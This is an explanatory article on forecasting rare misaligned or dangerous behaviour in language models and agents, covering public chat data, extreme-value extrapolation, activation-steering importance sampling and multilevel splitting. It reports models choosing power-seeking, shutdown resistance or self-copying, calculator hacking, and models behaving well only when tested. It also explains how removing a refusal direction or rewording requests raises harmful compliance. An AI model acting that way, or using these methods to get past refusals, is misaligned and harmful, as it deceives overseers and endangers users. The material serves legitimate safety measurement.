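Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection, could be used instead. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. The newer models answered the last user message in 100,000 of these conversations.

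Forecasts based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a category 63.9% of the time. Most outsiders would have to grade without seeing the models' reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the graders raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1 in the categories other than forbidden content, but that difference could be due to chance.

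In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined where public data fail to predict misbehavior. In tests using WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use. But for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so the sample had little that would provoke misbehavior in an agent.

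Anyone can use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This may mean that ordinary chat predicts dangerous behavior well, but the researchers also consider that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults such as making things up. They also note that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models.

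### Behavior too rare for the sample

Before they saw the outcomes, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior in more than 0.00286% of conversations, or one in 35,000. They assumed that their audit would find any behavior that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 real conversations, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, they could allow each one at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. That requires an expected count of about 20 in 700,000, which gives the predicted limit.

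The audit found nothing new, as predicted. But this threshold applies to the check after release. On the same assumptions, an audit of 200,000 simulated replies would have a threshold of about one in 10,000. The assumption that the audit catches every behavior with ten examples is also generous, since its only evidence is the case of calculator hacking.

Measuring a known behavior takes fewer examples than discovering a new one. Even so, OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a company's models write 100 million replies a day, a behavior at that rate could occur 500 times a day. That may be acceptable for calculator hacking, but not for helping with a serious attack or destroying a company's records.

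Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing even one case. The samples for coding agents are even smaller. Neither model in the Astra comparison had a level 4 flag, but by the rule of three, 54,218 runs without one are compatible with a rate as high as one in 18,000.

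Researchers can try to estimate lower rates by extrapolation or by deliberately sampling risky conversations. Neither approach would help with requests that people start making only after a model can carry them out, because the old conversations don't contain such requests.

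## Estimating dangerous behavior too rare to appear in tests

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something dangerous each time someone uses it. The behavior has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but it should happen about 1,000 times in a billion uses. By the rule of three, ruling out such a rate with 95% confidence would take three million tests in which the behavior never appears.

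Researchers can still try to estimate the rate in two ways. One is to measure how close ordinary queries come to causing the behavior, then extrapolate to a larger number of queries. The other is to sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration.

### Elicitation probability

Because language models sample their words, a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a given behavior its elicitation probability:

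r(x) = P(the output shows the behavior | the query is x)

Two queries may both get a refusal when each is run once, even though one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eliciting dangerous behavior and the other has a 1 in a trillion chance. The first query is a warning that a similar one might elicit the behavior more often.

Much of the risk comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the dangerous behavior. Let R(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. If users send n queries, R(n) is a reasonable forecast of the highest elicitation probability among them. With 1,000 test queries, researchers can estimate R(100) and, roughly, R(1,000), but they have to extrapolate to get R(100,000).

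To do this, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln r)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. The researchers assume the Gumbel type, for which the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. The logarithm of that share then lies on a straight line:

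ln(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

where ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. In terms of probabilities, the line becomes

−ln R(n) = C · n^(−k)

where k = −1/a and C = exp(−kb). Every tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks the logarithm of R(n) by the same factor.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves from −8 to −4. If this pattern continues, it should reach −2 for one query in 10,000 and −1 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behavior about 10% of the time, although the worst query in the test set did so only about once in 10,000 attempts.

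Small measurement errors can change the forecast a lot. If the figure for one query in 1,000 had been 10⁻⁵, the same calculation would have given about 1% instead of 10%. Fitting ten points makes the forecast steadier, but it still depends on which queries are in the test set. The choice of the Gumbel type is based partly on an analogy with how language models' errors fall as training grows, so the support for it is mainly experimental.

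### How accurate the extrapolations were

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts about instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling would have taken a lot of computation, so in most experiments the researchers calculated the probability that a model would write a specific harmful sentence, or a keyword in it. They typically used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

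In another set of experiments, the researchers varied the system prompt, the instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medicine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions where one option was to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

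| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query's chance of producing the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries that make the harmful keyword likely | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that at least one answer is the harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest chance of a misaligned choice under any system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make the misaligned choice more likely than not | 1.05 | 4.1 |

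The Gumbel method did better than the baseline in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Its forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average to bring the overall average up to 1.7. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

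The forecasts for misaligned choices look much better partly because the worst system prompts often made such choices quite likely, which left less room for error on this scale. The average error in the probability itself was 0.05. When no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. Those are the cases where a company would most need a forecast. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well.

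A smaller experiment was closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query and counted those containing the keyword anywhere. Estimates of the worst query's risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In some cases, a later query worked more than half the time although no test query had. The method predicted 75% of these cases. A keyword is only a rough sign that an answer contains useful instructions.

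The researchers needed real results to check their forecasts against, so they forecast no further than about 1,000 times the number of test queries. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### Importance sampling

Even a single query's elicitation probability is expensive to measure when it is very low. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing outputs from an altered model, q, that misbehaves more often than the real model, p:

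P(harm) = E_q[1(harm) · p(y)/q(y)]

Here y is an output, p(y) and q(y) are its probabilities under the two models, and 1(harm) is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. E_q is the average over outputs from q. The weight p(y)/q(y) corrects for how much more often q produces that output than p does.

Suppose a coding agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of issuing a particular destructive command, and an altered version issues it one time in five. The weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 samples from the altered agent, about 100 will contain the command. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. The same number of samples from the real agent would have a 95% chance of not containing the command.

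In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built q by steering a model's activations. They took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests as the direction associated with refusing. Removing part of that direction while the model writes makes it more likely to comply.

If the steering is too strong, the altered model writes harmful answers that the original model would almost never write, and the estimates become unstable. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for a suitable strength and blended in some of the original model's probabilities. They could also let the original model take over after the first few tokens.

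Researchers tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling generally matched the estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers report that they could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

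But the comparison is weak at that level. A reference set of 10,000 ordinary samples should contain one harmful answer on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The comparison also left out requests for which the reference set had no harmful answers. Some of the estimates were as low as five in a trillion, which no sample of this size could confirm.

Rewording a request can also greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Ordinary sampling supported the general pattern: with 100 attempts per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the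 worst rewordings.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This was much easier than Jones and colleagues' task, because the larger group was only about twice the size of the smaller one and probably contained other rewordings of the same requests. The two methods could be combined by using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities and the Gumbel line to extrapolate from them to more queries.

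### Earlier work on crashes and single words

Importance sampling had already worked on whole episodes of an agent's behavior. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated car and a simulated humanoid, both trained by reinforcement learning. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random episodes, more than its training had used, would have had less than a 95% chance of including a fall.

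The researchers trained a network to predict the chance of failure, f(x), from the starting situation x, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier, weaker versions. The researchers then chose starting situations with probability proportional to

p(x) · √f(x)

and weighted the results to correct for this choice. With a perfect predictor, the square root gives the most precise estimate. A start that is 100 times as dangerous as another gets ten times the extra attention, so milder risks still appear in the sample.

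In the median case, the predictor found a fall after 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing, and for the car it was 198 times faster. Estimating the failure rate took more work because the sample had to cover every common kind of failure. To get within a factor of three with 95% confidence, the method needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, and 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000.

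Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often a random input would make a small language model choose a particular next token. They used about four billion samples to measure the true rates, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that triggered the token. Their main alternative, which did not require finding such inputs, split each recorded set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part, turning n samples into n² artificial ones. The estimate was the share of artificial samples that would produce the token.

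Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but Wu and Hilton give an example where it would fail. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, but they could still estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that searching for inputs that produce the rarest tokens often finds none, so the estimate is zero. Recombining activations tends to overestimate, because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they are not always. That method can still be the better choice if underestimates do much more harm than false alarms.

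### Unfamiliar queries and sudden changes

Jones and colleagues drew both their test queries and the later queries from the same source, but real attackers change their approach after a refusal. The rewording experiment suggests that even small changes in what people type can shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues propose updating the forecasts during deployment as new queries arrive.

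A probability also means little unless we know which queries it covers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would use excessive computing resources. They generated the prompts with another language model, so the results may help compare models on those prompts but are not rates for real users' queries.

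Extrapolation also assumes that the risk keeps rising in the same way beyond the test set. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes a model misbehave nine times out of ten. A test set of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including the phrase. The line would almost certainly be fitted to ordinary queries alone, so it would not reflect the phrase's effect.

A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would be especially dangerous. Wu and Hilton suggest looking for this behavior using a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real situation at least a tiny probability. An estimate over that distribution could in principle include the misbehavior, but only if the method can handle extremely low probabilities.

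### Mistakes by the grader

If the true rate of harm is one in a million and a grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, the measured rate will be about one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times too high. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates how often the real model writes something the grader would flag.

It does give researchers plenty of flagged outputs to check for false alarms. Harmful outputs the grader missed are harder to find. Angell and colleagues note that a capable misaligned system might cause harm in ways a grader would not recognize.

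Even with a perfect grader, checking estimates of low rates takes a great many samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) gives a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000. At that rate, the larger of its ordinary sample sizes, 1,048,576, yields only about 13 events, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the estimate. For a one-in-a-billion event, reducing the standard error to 10% of the true rate would take about 100 billion samples.

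### Failures the altered model misses

Suppose the coding agent can destroy files in two ways. In any run, it deletes a folder with probability 0.00006 and overwrites one with probability 0.00004. The altered agent deletes a folder with probability 0.2 but overwrites one with probability only 0.000001.

A test of 500 samples will nearly always contain about 100 deletions and no overwrites, giving an estimate of 0.00006. In about one in 2,000 such tests, an overwrite will appear with a weight of 40 and raise the estimate to about 0.08. The average over many tests is correct, but a company that runs only one test will almost certainly get an estimate that is 40% too low, and it won't be able to tell from the data.

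The gap would be much larger if most of the danger came from overwriting. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, stress that stable weights in a sample are not proof that q covers every kind of failure, because the failures q misses don't appear in the sample. This is a serious limit on steering a model away from refusal, which may be a good way to study requests the model ought to refuse but may not make an agent more likely to carelessly delete the wrong folder.

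Yang and colleagues trained q by changing the model's weights (its learned parameters, not the importance weights above). They rewarded q for moving toward the rare event and penalized it for moving too far from the original model. They tested this on events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, such as a particular word appearing in the output, where they could check the estimates against precise reference values. For one group of rare words in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, estimating the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time took about 1,100 samples from q, compared with about 92 million from the original model. Training each q used another 38,400 samples.

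The method's advantage shrank when an event could happen in more ways. For outputs that had to contain three words in any order, it needed at most 196 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and this advantage fell to at most 11 times once the researchers counted training. An agent can act destructively in far more ways than three words can be ordered, so the advantage may be smaller still.

### Long tasks

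The language-model experiments by Jones, Angell and Yang all concerned single answers. To apply extrapolation to an agent, researchers could treat each task as a query and define its elicitation probability as the chance that a complete run includes a dangerous action. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times would require 100,000 complete runs. Researchers would also need about ten tasks with at least one dangerous run to have enough points to fit the line. The result would forecast how likely a dangerous action might be on the worst task, but not which action the agent would take or when.

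Multiplying the measured risk of one action by the number of actions could give a badly wrong estimate, because one bad action can make the next more likely. In AISI's replays, for example, several models often continued an attack, though they almost never started one in new scenarios.

Importance sampling has a different problem with long runs. The weight for an output is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the real model gives each token a probability 5% higher than q does, the weight is about 11 after 50 tokens and about 10²¹ after 1,000. One run with a weight that large would almost entirely determine the estimate, whatever the other runs in the sample showed.

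Angell and colleagues propose an untested formula for conversations with several turns. It multiplies the model's probability ratios across the turns and uses a simulator for the user's replies. The formula would treat an agent's tool results like those replies. If only the agent differs between the two versions, the server responds to the same call with the same probabilities in both, so those probabilities cancel out of the weight. Researchers would still need a safe copy of the server or a simulator.

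Uesato and colleagues avoided the growing product by changing only the starting situation and letting the real agent run normally from there. Their estimates covered entire episodes, and their approach is the most direct precedent for long tasks. But it depends on earlier versions of the agent failing in similar ways, so it would not have worked for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1.

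Another option is multilevel splitting, which Parulekar and Liu adapted for activations. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding an administrator's password, a 1% chance of then using it, and a 1% chance of deleting a database after that, the whole sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Researchers could save the runs that reach each step and restart from there, instead of waiting for the whole sequence to happen by chance.

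To do this, they need a way to measure progress toward the harm. Yang and colleagues point out that an event such as deleting important data may have no natural measure of progress. If researchers tracked progress by whether the agent had found a password, they could easily miss cases where it deleted files it already had permission to change.
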